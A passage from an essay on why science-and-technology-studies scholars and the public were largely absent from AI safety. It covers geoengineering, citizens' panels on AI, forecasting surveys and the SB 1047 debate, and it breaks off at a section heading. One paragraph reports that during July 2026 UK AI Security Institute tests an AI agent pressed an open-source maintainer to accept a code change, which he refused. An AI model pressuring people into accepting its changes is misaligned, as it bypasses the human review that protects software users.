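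Jack Stilgoe's contact with the field was an appearance on a Future of Life Institute podcast in November 2017, *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe*, alongside Maynard, a physicist turned risk specialist. Stilgoe already thought that speculative, long-term dangers got too much attention, as he later argued in *Science*. He also said that scientists who gather to assess a risk usually frame it in a way that leads to a technical solution, and that the answer to superintelligence was normally "more AI not less AI", supplied by engineers instead of politicians.

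This was a fair description of much AI safety work in 2017, but it became less accurate in 2023, when the institute that had invited Stilgoe called for a pause. He objects that engineers who overlook political remedies may miss the most effective ones, and that even if they don't, the choice isn't theirs alone. He cited the campaign against autonomous weapons as a reason for optimism, because it called on the people who control armed forces to act.

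### Five possible reasons

The field's small size early on explains some of the absence of STS scholars. Jehn and colleagues found only about ten documents on existential or global catastrophic risk in 2010, against more than 150 in 2023, and a field as small as it was in 2010 will lack most disciplines by chance. People have suggested several reasons why so few STS scholars joined as the field grew, and each leads us to expect something different elsewhere.

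| Possible reason | What we would expect if it were the main one |
|---|---|
| The institutes recruited mostly from philosophy and the sciences | STS scholars take part in similar subjects when somebody invites them |
| Private donors paid for the research, and much of it appeared on forums | STS scholars take part where public funders pay and ask for social research |
| STS scholars prefer technologies that exist and distrust speculation | They avoid any technology that is still only an idea |
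| They dislike the field's politics | They avoid projects whose aims they dislike |
| They don't want to help govern what they study | They turn down advisory roles generally |

Geoengineering is a good test because it was also speculative and potentially catastrophic. When Britain's Royal Society published a report on it in 2009, nobody had tried to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. Yet Rayner sat on the report's working group with climate scientists and engineers. That year he and several colleagues wrote the Oxford Principles, which call for public participation in decisions about geoengineering and independent assessment of its effects. One co-author, the philosopher Julian Savulescu, directed the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. According to Sandberg, FHI spent its early years sharing offices with that centre.

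STS scholars also influenced an experiment. In 2011 a British project called SPICE planned to pump water up a one-kilometre hose held aloft by a balloon, to learn how a much longer hose might one day deliver particles. The research councils that funded the project set up a panel to review the trial beforehand, and the STS scholar Phil Macnaghten served on it. The panel wanted the researchers to learn more about the views of the public and other interested groups. The trial was postponed, and in 2012 the project's leader cancelled it, partly because of a dispute over a patent application. Stilgoe followed the scientists and wrote a book about them, *Experiment Earth* (2015).

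### Invitations and money

The geoengineering case fits the first two reasons well. Oxford philosophers could work with STS scholars, as Savulescu did. Rayner and Macnaghten took part because a scientific academy and public funders had set up bodies with places for scholars like them. The published histories contain no sign that FHI or CSER did the same in their early years.

The institutes' choice of subjects also made them less likely to meet STS scholars. FHI looked for important questions that others had overlooked, and Hecker suggests that researchers concentrated on new technologies because climate change already had plenty of attention. STS scholars had been studying climate science since the 1990s.

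Nanotechnology helps to separate the effect of funding from the effect of having physical equipment to study, such as a balloon and a hose. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler, who later worked at FHI, warned that tiny self-replicating machines might consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo". In 2003 the US Congress passed a law that called for research into nanotechnology's social effects, and in 2005 the National Science Foundation began paying for a centre at Arizona State University, where STS scholars did much of this research. Nobody had built Drexler's machines by then, and nobody has since. Most of the centre's work dealt with less dramatic possibilities, but its existence shows that STS scholars will study a technology with a highly speculative future if a government pays them to.

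If private funding kept STS scholars out, they should have found it easiest to join FHI in its early years. Sandberg recalls that the institute lacked unrestricted money then, so it had to pursue academic grants and write papers that other academics would recognise, and outside faculty members sat on some of its appointment panels. But this is a weaker test, because FHI had only three posts to fill and the absence of STS scholars from them proves nothing.

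Publishing on forums probably mattered as well, since people rarely join a debate they haven't noticed. Hecker found that political scientists had barely discussed existential-risk research by 2018, apart from two passing references by scholars of international relations. Historians were missing too. This suggests that the main obstacle wasn't peculiar to STS, since STS scholars' tastes alone wouldn't explain the absence of other disciplines.

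### Distrust of speculation

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann gave the best-known argument against studying imaginary technologies in "If and Then", a 2007 article about the ethics of nanotechnology. He noticed that ethicists often start with a possibility, such as "if we could connect brains to computers", and move to a consequence that seems to demand attention now, by which point the reader has forgotten the "if". Like Bareis and colleagues later, he thought that concern about implausible futures takes attention away from the technologies that are actually arriving.

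Rebecca Roache, a philosopher at FHI, replied in the same journal in 2008 that refusing to discuss speculative cases would leave scientists without guidance on some of the most important choices. She had a point, because by the time a technology is certain it may be too late to change it. Nordmann's warning is best read as a rule to remember that a speculative argument depends on an "if". Joe Carlsmith follows this rule when he assigns a probability to each step of his argument about AI.

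Distrust of speculation seems to have affected which parts of AI research STS scholars chose to engage with. In 2021, *AI Development for the Public Interest* contrasted AI safety with fair machine learning, which tries to stop automated decisions from discriminating. Researchers in fair machine learning engaged actively with criticism from STS and studied systems already in use, such as software that helps courts decide whom to detain before trial. AI safety researchers reasoned about future systems and, according to the paper, lacked a historical outlook and a habit of questioning their own methods. This contrast lends some support to the explanation, but fair machine learning also had its own conference, which welcomed other disciplines, so subject matter can't fully explain the difference.

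STS scholars have studied geoengineering, so they don't avoid every imagined technology. In SPICE they could observe engineers, funders and a planned trial, whereas thought experiments about superintelligence gave them nothing to observe. If STS scholars are drawn to what they can observe, more of them should have turned to AI safety once it had large organisations and government institutes. The interview studies by Ahmed, Taillandier and their colleagues fit that pattern. Both appeared after 2023, though Taillandier's group had begun its interviews years earlier.

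### Politics and complicity

Many scholars in the humanities had reasons to dislike existential-risk research. Schuster and Woods object to a passage in Bostrom's 2002 paper that classifies the annihilation of a people as a "local" risk and calls even the worst historical catastrophes "mere ripples" from the perspective of humanity as a whole. They find this callous and accuse the field of ignoring what Indigenous peoples know about living through the destruction of their societies. They cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who argues that Indigenous peoples have already endured the hardships that other people fear from climate change.

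Bostrom was defining a category, and someone can think genocide is among the worst things that ever happened without calling it a threat to the whole species. So the dispute is partly about values and words. But Whyte's point also exposes a gap in the analysis. Ord counts a collapse with no recovery as an existential catastrophe, and people whose ancestors rebuilt their communities after a collapse have evidence about what recovery requires.

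The humanities scholars' distaste is well documented, but its effect on who joined the field is not. Dislike of a project does not always keep people away from it. Macnaghten helped to review the SPICE trial, and in 2013 he and the sociologist Bronislaw Szerszynski argued that cooling the planet with particles would be hard to reconcile with democracy. Distaste might stop STS scholars from taking a salary from the field's donors but not from studying and criticising the field.

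A better-documented example of the fear of complicity comes from synthetic biology. In 2006 the anthropologist Paul Rabinow began leading the social research at SynBERC, a publicly funded American engineering centre. He wanted to rethink with the biologists what their work was for, while some of the engineers hoped for practical help with safety and security. He complained that the biologists ignored him, and he gave up the role after about five years. His experience might well discourage others, but he did accept the invitation, as did Rayner and Macnaghten. Worries about complicity therefore seem to explain why such collaborations go badly better than why they never begin.

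Few STS scholars joined, most likely for fairly mundane reasons. The institutes were small and recruited mostly from disciplines their founders knew, no public funder asked them to include social researchers, and for years there was little for an STS scholar to observe. Dislike and distrust then discouraged people who might have overcome these obstacles. This explanation rests on a handful of cases, and geoengineering differs from AI safety in several ways at once, so comparing the two can't show how much each factor mattered. It would be cheap to survey STS scholars on whether they had known about the institutes, received an invitation or turned one down, but nobody seems to have done so.

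### What each side missed

Existential-risk researchers missed evidence about how hard it is to put technical knowledge into practice. Hecker quotes a 2014 paper in which Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord say that a single undetected terrorist group would be able to develop and deploy engineered pathogens, because the knowledge and equipment required are modest compared with those for a nuclear weapon. Kathleen Vogel, an STS scholar, had examined such claims in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2012). She interviewed scientists who had done the relevant work and found that much of it depended on hands-on skills that written instructions don't convey, and that even expert laboratories struggled to repeat one another's results.

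Vogel's findings don't show that an attack is impossible, and better equipment or advice from AI systems may reduce the need for practical skill. But anyone estimating the danger needs to know how much of the barrier is skill and how quickly that barrier is falling. Ord's one-in-30 estimate for engineered pandemics depends partly on this, so leaving it out is a gap in the analysis.

Because few STS scholars joined the field, STS lost the chance to watch it form. In the 1980s the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson lived among the weapons scientists at the Livermore laboratory in California. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996) he showed how designing and testing bombs gave them a sense of mastery over the weapons, which helped them believe that deterrence would hold. Their confidence was itself relevant to nuclear risk, and he learned about it by living among them.

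Nobody seems to have done the same at FHI. Taillandier's group interviewed people in Oxford, and Hecker went to the public events, but neither sat in the office while researchers decided which dangers to take seriously. Those decisions would have been worth watching, because the institute moved from human enhancement to AI in only a few years. Sandberg says that *Superintelligence* grew out of a chapter on AI in a book on existential risk that Bostrom began in 2009. The institute has since closed, and the fullest record of its work is Sandberg's, which he warns is biased and incomplete.

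## Public panels on AI: what lay deliberation can add

The general public, like STS scholars, was missing from AI safety. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes years in which researchers, executives and the policymakers they knew talked mainly to one another and saw little point in explaining the subject to everyone else. Since 2023, a few companies, charities and universities have asked groups of ordinary people what they think about AI.

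Members of the public can supply facts that experts lack, as the Cumbrian farmers did. They can also judge what is acceptable, such as how much danger a benefit is worth, and choose the questions by insisting on a subject that the organisers left out. Facts come from people with the relevant experience, however few or unusual they are, but a judgement made on everyone's behalf should come from a group that resembles the population.

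### Eleven people at the Bletchley summit

The People's Panel on AI met in London in the week of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Connected by Data, a British non-profit that campaigns for a public say over data and AI, organised it and chose eleven people by lottery to reflect the mix of the population. They spent several days at the AI Fringe, a programme of public talks held alongside the summit, where they questioned experts and discussed what they heard with facilitators' help.

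The panel's seven recommendations included a global body for AI in which citizens and impartial experts would sit with governments, a British system of governance with citizens at its centre, training for people whose jobs AI changes, and a national conversation about the technology. None of them set a limit on the risk of catastrophe, which the governments had met at Bletchley to discuss.

The panel had no formal link to the summit, and the governments published their declaration on the summit's first day, before the panel had finished. Two weeks later, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023), Connected by Data reported one outside reference to the panel's work, in an environmental charity's account of an event on AI and climate change, and asked readers to send in others. One member wrote that the experience had left them "with a lot of hope", but no government decision seems to have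 changed because of the panel.

The panel's clearest contribution was its choice of questions. The summit concentrated on the most powerful models and what they might do, while the panel, which was free to pick its subjects, spent much of its effort on work, education and who would be included in the discussions. But the panel had only eleven members, and another panel drawn by the same lottery might have chosen different questions.

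### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that experiments with public participation in technology, asked roughly 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution.

A survey company recruited participants to match the population by age, sex, income and region, and screened out people who knew little about AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. The organisers wrote the first 21 statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each. They received little information beyond a short introduction and never met or argued with one another, so the exercise was closer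 to an interactive survey than to an assembly.

The organisers removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant or technically unworkable, merged similar ones, and rewrote those with broad support as instructions to a model. About half of the resulting ideas matched Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more weight on balanced and objective answers and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

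Anthropic then trained one small model on the public constitution and another on its own constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who chatted with them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. Anthropic never released that model, but in March 2024 it added a principle about respect for disability rights to Claude 3's constitution and credited the experiment.

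That is a small but rare effect on a real product. Anthropic already wanted its models to treat people fairly, so the public had pointed out a gap in the analysis. But the participants were choosing rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic decided what to do with their answers. Nobody asked them whether the company should build more powerful models or what chance of disaster would be too high.

### No assembly on catastrophe

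None of the citizens' assemblies or deliberative polls held in 2025 and 2026, including the best-designed ones, seems to have asked a representative group how much catastrophic risk from AI it would accept.

In October 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a Deliberative Poll on AI. The organisers of such a poll survey a sample of the population, give participants balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. They also survey a control group that doesn't deliberate, to help separate the effects of the discussion from those of news that week. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively.

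The participants considered proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which regulates software that helps make decisions such as who gets a job, a home or medical treatment. The act doesn't focus on generative AI, the kind that many safety researchers fear. Colorado had passed it in 2024 and had already postponed its start to June 2026, so the poll could inform amendments but not the decision to pass the act. Even with perfectly random samples, the national percentages could be off by about 7 points either way, and Colorado's by about 14.

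A month later the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* brought together residents of French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, ran the assembly with the University of Geneva and Demoscan, an organisation that runs citizens' panels. Members met in person for four full days and wrote proposals for political authorities. The organisers had first surveyed 734 residents, which gave them a picture of opinion before the deliberation. They described the panel as only as representative as a four-day commitment allowed.

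| | Facts | Judgements of what is acceptable | Choice of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel, 2023 | Little or nothing | Yes, in general terms | Yes, with wide freedom |
| Public constitution, 2023 | Little or nothing | Yes, on how a chatbot should behave | Partly, through added statements |
| Stanford's Deliberative Poll, 2025 | Little or nothing | Yes, on the proposals in one law | Hardly, since the law set the topics |

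So far, public panels on AI have mostly produced judgements. This fits their design, because a lottery that selects typical people is unlikely to find unusual knowledge. If one adult in 5,000 maintained a widely used piece of software, a randomly chosen assembly of 100 people would have about a 2 per cent chance of including such a person.

### Who knows AI as the farmers knew their hills

For AI, the knowledge most like the farmers' knowledge of sheep and grass belongs to people who work every day with the systems AI might damage or enter. They include operators of power grids and hospital networks, security staff who sort real attacks from false alarms, and volunteers who maintain open-source software.

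Anyone is free to use and change open-source code, but a maintainer decides which changes go into the official version. In July 2026, during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), an AI agent pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept a code change, and he refused. His refusal protected people who had never heard of the project, and it relied on the ordinary habit of not accepting code just because someone insists.

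Such a check can fail too. In 2024 somebody using the name Jia Tan hid a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use, after about two years of helpful contributions. Other accounts, probably fake, had pushed the tired volunteer who ran the project to share control. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the back door after wondering why logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. A programmer without his sense of what was normal would probably have ignored the delay.

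Software maintainers and security staff could improve an assessment of AI risk, much as a laboratory technician could correct a pandemic model that assumes everyone follows the safety rules. Maintainers know how often a second person reads a code change before it is accepted, and security staff know how many alarms they ignore on a busy night.

Their knowledge has limits, as the farmers' did. A maintainer can tell that a change is unwelcome and reject it without knowing whether the agent was following its instructions or pursuing some goal of its own. He also has no special insight into machines much more capable than today's. Risk assessors should therefore find such people and interview them as specialists. Putting them in a citizens' assembly would waste what they know, because its job is to weigh what everyone should accept.

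Another group knows AI through what it has done to them. Transformer's examples include women humiliated by faked sexual images, graduates looking for work, and content moderators in Nairobi who view traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. They can report harms that developers overlook. Their reports are good evidence about the present, and bear on catastrophe mainly by showing how quickly companies respond to complaints.

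### What the public thinks the chances are

Surveys have also asked the public to estimate the chance of human extinction, which is a question of fact. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one alongside its 2022 tournament, and its research director, Ezra Karger, described the results to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Several hundred people recruited online gave a median chance of 5 per cent that humanity would be extinct by 2100 and 2 per cent that AI would be the cause. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger's first thought was that the institute could have "just asked random people on the internet" instead.

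The researchers then asked the same people again, this time giving them eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities for comparison. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction dropped to one in 15 million, and of extinction caused by AI to one in 30 million. For extinction from any cause, the original estimate implies 415 million expected deaths and the revised one about 550.

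In a further experiment, the researchers removed the lowest reference points, and several people chose the lowest one left. They may have been trying to say "very unlikely" with whatever numbers they were given. Karger thought a high figure could mean the same thing, and recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist and put the probability that AI would wipe out humanity at about 15 per cent.

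Other surveys vary as widely. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15 per cent, but the most common answer was about 1 per cent. Yet, according to Transformer, a 2025 poll by the organisation Seismic found that people in every demographic group ranked existential risk last among their concerns about AI. Anyone who really thought there was a 15 per cent chance of everyone dying would be unlikely to rank it last. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what people believe, and an even poorer guide to what they want.

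The public's first answers resembled the experts', but this isn't much support for either group. The public's figure fell sharply when the method changed, and the institute had not tried the same experiment on experts or superforecasters, who might be harder to sway.

Experts and the public differed more clearly on a more modest question. In a survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. This counts against the idea that lay people exaggerate the danger of AI while better-informed people are calm. The public may be underrating accidents in power grids and cyberattacks, which the forecasters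 named most often as likely causes, or it may expect slower progress. People could check this forecast even if the event happened, unlike a forecast of extinction.

More discussion would probably not settle the larger numbers. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 per cent. After perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, they largely understood each other's arguments, but their estimates had hardly changed. The researchers also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the groups together, but the best of these would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. An assembly is therefore very unlikely to find the right probability in a weekend.

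The two groups were much closer on some other questions. Both thought it very likely that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. Karger suggested that people whose estimates of the danger differ tenfold might still agree on policies such as making AI companies liable for harm. An assembly could consider policies of that kind.

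### GM Nation

Britain had already held a large public debate about a disputed technology. In 2003 the government paid for GM Nation, a debate run by an independent board on whether farmers should be allowed to grow genetically modified crops commercially. The board first held workshops where ordinary people said which issues they wanted to discuss, and it based the debate on those issues. More than 600 meetings followed in June and July, and the organisers received almost 37,000 feedback forms. More than half of the people who returned a form never wanted to see GM crops grown in the country.

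The meetings were open to anyone, so people with strong opinions were more likely to attend. The board had foreseen this and also recruited ten groups, totalling 77 people who were not already involved. Each group met twice, and in the two weeks between meetings its members researched the subject themselves. As they learned more, they became more worried about the risks but also more willing to accept some benefits, such as medical uses and help for poor countries. Academics evaluating the exercise surveyed a representative sample and found that about 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it, and many were undecided. The open meetings had correctly reflected public unease but overstated outright opposition.

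The debate was also badly timed, so participants had to discuss the crops without evidence that the government considered important. The government's review of the science appeared only as the public stage ended, and the results of its large field trials came out that October.

### Difficulty and framing

GM Nation is relevant to the most common doubt about panels on AI, that the subject is too hard. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer there was "a huge epistemic gap" between people who follow AI closely and everyone else. He had no solution, and doubted that people without the background could contribute productively. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, answered that he could explain the dangers to his parents.

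Both may be right, but about different tasks. The 77 people in the GM groups could take in arguments on both sides and change their views in more than one direction, which is what a judgement about acceptable risk requires. Nobody would have asked them to check the genetics. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI range from well under 1 per cent to over 10 per cent, and neither the experts nor a lay panel could tell which is right. But a panel could still hear those estimates and consider what a company should have to show before it takes a risk that large.

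A more serious worry is that whoever writes the briefing can shape what a panel thinks. The organisers of the public constitution chose the opening statements, decided which contributions were workable and wrote the final wording. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a permanent council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would select three constitutions for AI models. Members would first study AI for three months using materials compiled by experts in government and industry, so they would judge the industry partly on information it had supplied.

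*Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) treats the acceptable level of existential risk as a matter for public deliberation, but warns that people disengage from remote dangers, a condition it calls "existential fatigue". Its proposed remedies include using AI to combine citizens' contributions and support their discussions. This could help a large assembly, but an AI system summarising views about AI could slant them in ways that are hard to detect. Organisers could reduce this danger by having people check a sample of the summaries against the original contributions.

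GM Nation suggests that a better remedy is to let the public help set the agenda before anyone writes the briefing. Its participants widened the discussion from the safety of the crops to the power of the companies selling them and whether the government could be trusted to regulate them. A technical review would not have raised those questions. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) wants a global citizens' assembly that is independent of both national governments and the companies building the most advanced models. Independence from funders is harder to achieve, because the people most willing to pay for interpreters and flights usually want a particular answer.

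### Speed and secrecy

AI can also move faster than an assembly. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate took about nine months in 2019 and 2020. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, and nobody could have called an assembly in time to consider that order.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, proposes dividing the work between specialists and citizens. Specialists should diagnose an incident, because that takes speed, technical knowledge and sometimes access to dangerous information. Citizens should decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether they kept to it. Democracies already treat the police in a similar way. Officers don't hold a vote before making an arrest, but they act under laws that others wrote and can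 be taken to court.

Rules written in advance may not fit an event nobody imagined, and surprises are common with AI. A permanent assembly could meet again when that happens. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for a permanent one, and Frazier would let a government agency reconvene his council if advances in AI's capabilities made its decisions outdated. Both would cost more than a single event, and members who serve for years come to resemble the insiders they were meant to check.

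Secrecy is the strongest reason for keeping some questions away from a panel. A report on how a model could help somebody make a pathogen shouldn't go to 100 randomly chosen people, and companies also protect their methods for commercial reasons. But a panel rarely needs such details to judge what is acceptable. American juries have decided espionage cases under a 1980 law that lets prosecutors replace secret documents with summaries if a judge finds that the defendant can still get a fair trial. An assembly on AI could work the same way, with an independent specialist reading the full report and confirming that the summary isn't misleading. This fails if a company alone decides what is too dangerous to disclose, because it could claim danger to hide something embarrassing.

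### Whether anyone listens

The evidence from earlier exercises is least encouraging on whether they influence policy. In March 2004 the British government rejected a general ban on GM crops and said it would decide case by case on scientific evidence. It approved one type of maize in principle, with conditions, and refused the beet and oilseed rape that had done badly in the field trials. A few weeks later the maker of the maize withdrew it, complaining that the conditions made it uneconomic. No GM crop was grown commercially, which is what most participants in the public debate had wanted, but this had more to do with the trials and the company's decision than with the debate.

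President Emmanuel Macron made a stronger promise to the French convention, saying that he would pass on its proposals "without filter". Its 150 members made 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, and parliament weakened many others. In early 2021 the members rated the government's use of their work about three out of ten.

Ireland did better with its 2017 assembly, in which 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and two thirds of voters accepted it in a referendum in May 2018. The difference was largely that the recommendation had a set route to a decision, because Ireland can only change its constitution by referendum. Politicians who disliked the proposal would have had to oppose it openly. People also already had the facts they needed to decide about abortion, which is less true of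 AI.

Panels on AI usually have no such route. The Edinburgh report cites a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 60 per cent of adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. Some organisers are trying to create a route. Connected by Data is now the temporary secretariat for the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to build citizens' deliberation into international AI governance. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next meeting of the United Nations' dialogue on AI governance. The People's Panel asked for something similar in 2023, so its ideas have lasted longer than the single reference in the bulletin suggested, though mainly among its organisers.

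Frazier's council would have leverage because companies that ignored its constitutions would lose federal contracts. But his plan covers only models that companies want to sell to the government. It would not cover a model that a company trains and uses internally, or the decision to train that model in the first place. If citizens are to have a say in how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, someone with authority over that decision has to promise beforehand to publish the panel's answer and either follow it or publicly explain why not.

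## California's SB 1047 and after: does criticising risk experts help those who dismiss the risk?

In 2024 California's legislature tried to take part of the decision about catastrophic risk away from AI companies by passing Senate Bill 1047, which would have made the largest developers assess whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Opponents called such dangers hypothetical, as several academic critics of AI risk had done, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Its supporters had reason to wonder whether the academics had helped defeat it. STS scholars had been asking themselves a similar question about climate change for twenty years.

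### Latour and the climate memo

Bruno Latour, a French sociologist who helped to found STS, read in the *New York Times* that the strategist Frank Luntz had advised Republicans to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". Luntz saw that the scientific debate on global warming was closing against them. Latour had spent much of his career showing how uncertain facts are while scientists are still establishing them. In *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (2004), he feared that "dangerous extremists" were now using the same argument to destroy evidence that could save lives. He also thought conspiracy theorists reasoned like careless social critics, since both start by disbelieving what people say and then explain it by hidden powers. He compared the conspiracy theorists' arguments to smuggled weapons that still bore the trademark "Made in Criticalland".

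Latour insisted that he was not recanting. He wanted critics to get closer to facts by studying how people come to care about them and what keeps those facts established.

Latour's evidence was that Luntz's tactic resembled arguments made in STS, and the passages he quotes from Luntz mention no sociologist. The tactic also has an older source. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, traces it to the tobacco companies, which hired a public relations firm in 1953 to contest the evidence that smoking causes cancer. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". A few physicists later used similar methods against the evidence on acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. STS took shape only in the 1970s, so the tobacco industry did not learn the tactic from it.

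### The 2017 argument over post-truth

The question returned after the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's first election. In *Post-truth?* (2017), the sociologist Sergio Sismondo, who edited *Social Studies of Science*, denied that STS was to blame. He pointed out that when STS scholars say a piece of knowledge could have been otherwise, they rarely mean that it could easily have been. Making a fact takes equipment, effort and ways of checking that a politician doesn't need to post a lie on social media.

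Harry Collins, Robert Evans and Martin Weinel replied in the same journal that STS clearly resonated with post-truth politics, whether or not one had caused the other. Their worry followed from Collins and Evans's older complaint that STS had no grounds for limiting who counts as an expert. Without such grounds, it's hard to say why a climatologist deserves more trust on climate than a president.

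Steve Fuller, a sociologist at Warwick, welcomed the connection between STS and post-truth. In *What are You Playing At?* (2017), he endorsed the post-truth idea of science as a game and thought it had been a core tenet of STS from the start. Baker and Oreskes (2017), in *It's No Game*, rejected that view and argued that science studies had obligations in a post-truth age.

Much of the dispute was about symmetry, Bloor's rule that true and false beliefs should be explained in the same way. Lynch (2017), in *STS, symmetry and post-truth*, asked what the rule had to do with contemporary politics, and Lynch (2020), in *We Have Never Been Anti-Science*, noted that people had begun to link it to media conventions. Symmetry tells historians how to explain beliefs and gives broadcasters no reason to treat them as equally likely, although giving a climate scientist and a denier equal time can look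 like an application of the rule.

Jasanoff and Simmet (2017), in *No funeral bells*, questioned whether there had ever been an age of truth to lose. Others doubted that STS had enough influence to have shaped the political climate. *Science Studies and its Mea Culpas*, in the Science Creative Quarterly, found it strange that scholars in "a marginal corner of the humanities" should claim to have created that climate. Hoffman (2018), in *The Responsibilities and Obligations of STS in a Moment of Post-Truth Demagoguery*, sensed that colleagues were anxious that their research had prepared the way for the authoritarian right, and tried to reassure them.

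None of them had much evidence about causes. The best-documented case of an STS scholar helping to contest established science in public is Fuller's 2005 testimony for a school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, that wanted pupils to hear about intelligent design as an alternative to evolution. The judge ruled against the board and cited Fuller's testimony as evidence that the intelligent design movement wanted to change the ground rules of science.

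### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill. One of its three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost over $100 million to train, and to versions of those models that cost more than $10 million to adapt.

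The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which it defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that a model helped someone to create or use
- mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did them
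- other harms of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Under the bill, a developer had to protect such a model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol and publish it with any secrets removed, all before training the model. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or punish employees who reported violations. It had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could sue, and from 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year.

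People disagreed about how far the bill concerned extinction. Wiener (2024) wrote that existential risks were "not the focus" and that he was worried about new pathogens and attacks on power grids and banks. But in June an analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) hearing had praised the bill as a framework for oversight in the face of possible "human extinction", and had quoted the 2023 statement. Opponents therefore had some basis for linking the bill to extinction, but they overstated the link, since someone who thinks extinction by AI is impossible could still want to prevent a cyberattack that costs 500 million dollars.

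### The opposition

Investors and trade associations mostly made economic arguments. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the venture capital firm co-founded by Marc Andreessen, told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead in technology. The trade group Chamber of Progress complained of "science fiction fantasies" in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* and said the bill had more in common with *The Terminator* than with the real world. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that some industry figures who dismissed the worries as science fiction had earlier raised safety concerns themselves.

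In a letter published by NetChoice (2024), eight business and free-market groups asked Newsom to veto the bill. They called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. They cited a study concluding that language models cannot learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. That finding has little bearing on the first danger in the bill, a person using a model to help make a weapon.

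The most influential criticism came from Democrats. Zoe Lofgren represents San Jose, in Silicon Valley, and was the senior Democrat on the science committee of the House of Representatives. On 7 August, Lofgren (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and faked sexual images. She objected that reliable safety tests did not yet exist, that developers would stop sharing open models if the law held them liable for misuse, and that companies might leave California. Seven other Californian members of Congress joined her in a letter to Newsom on 15 August.

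Wiener replied that California's legislature handled AI bills one at a time, that about 30 were still alive, and that several dealt with the harms she had listed. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had signed a letter supporting the bill with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Lessig (2024), in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, compared Lofgren's complaint to rejecting a bill on wildfires because it doesn't deal with floods. He added that nobody claimed AI had already caused mass casualties, and that the bill aimed to prevent them.

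### Newsom's reasons

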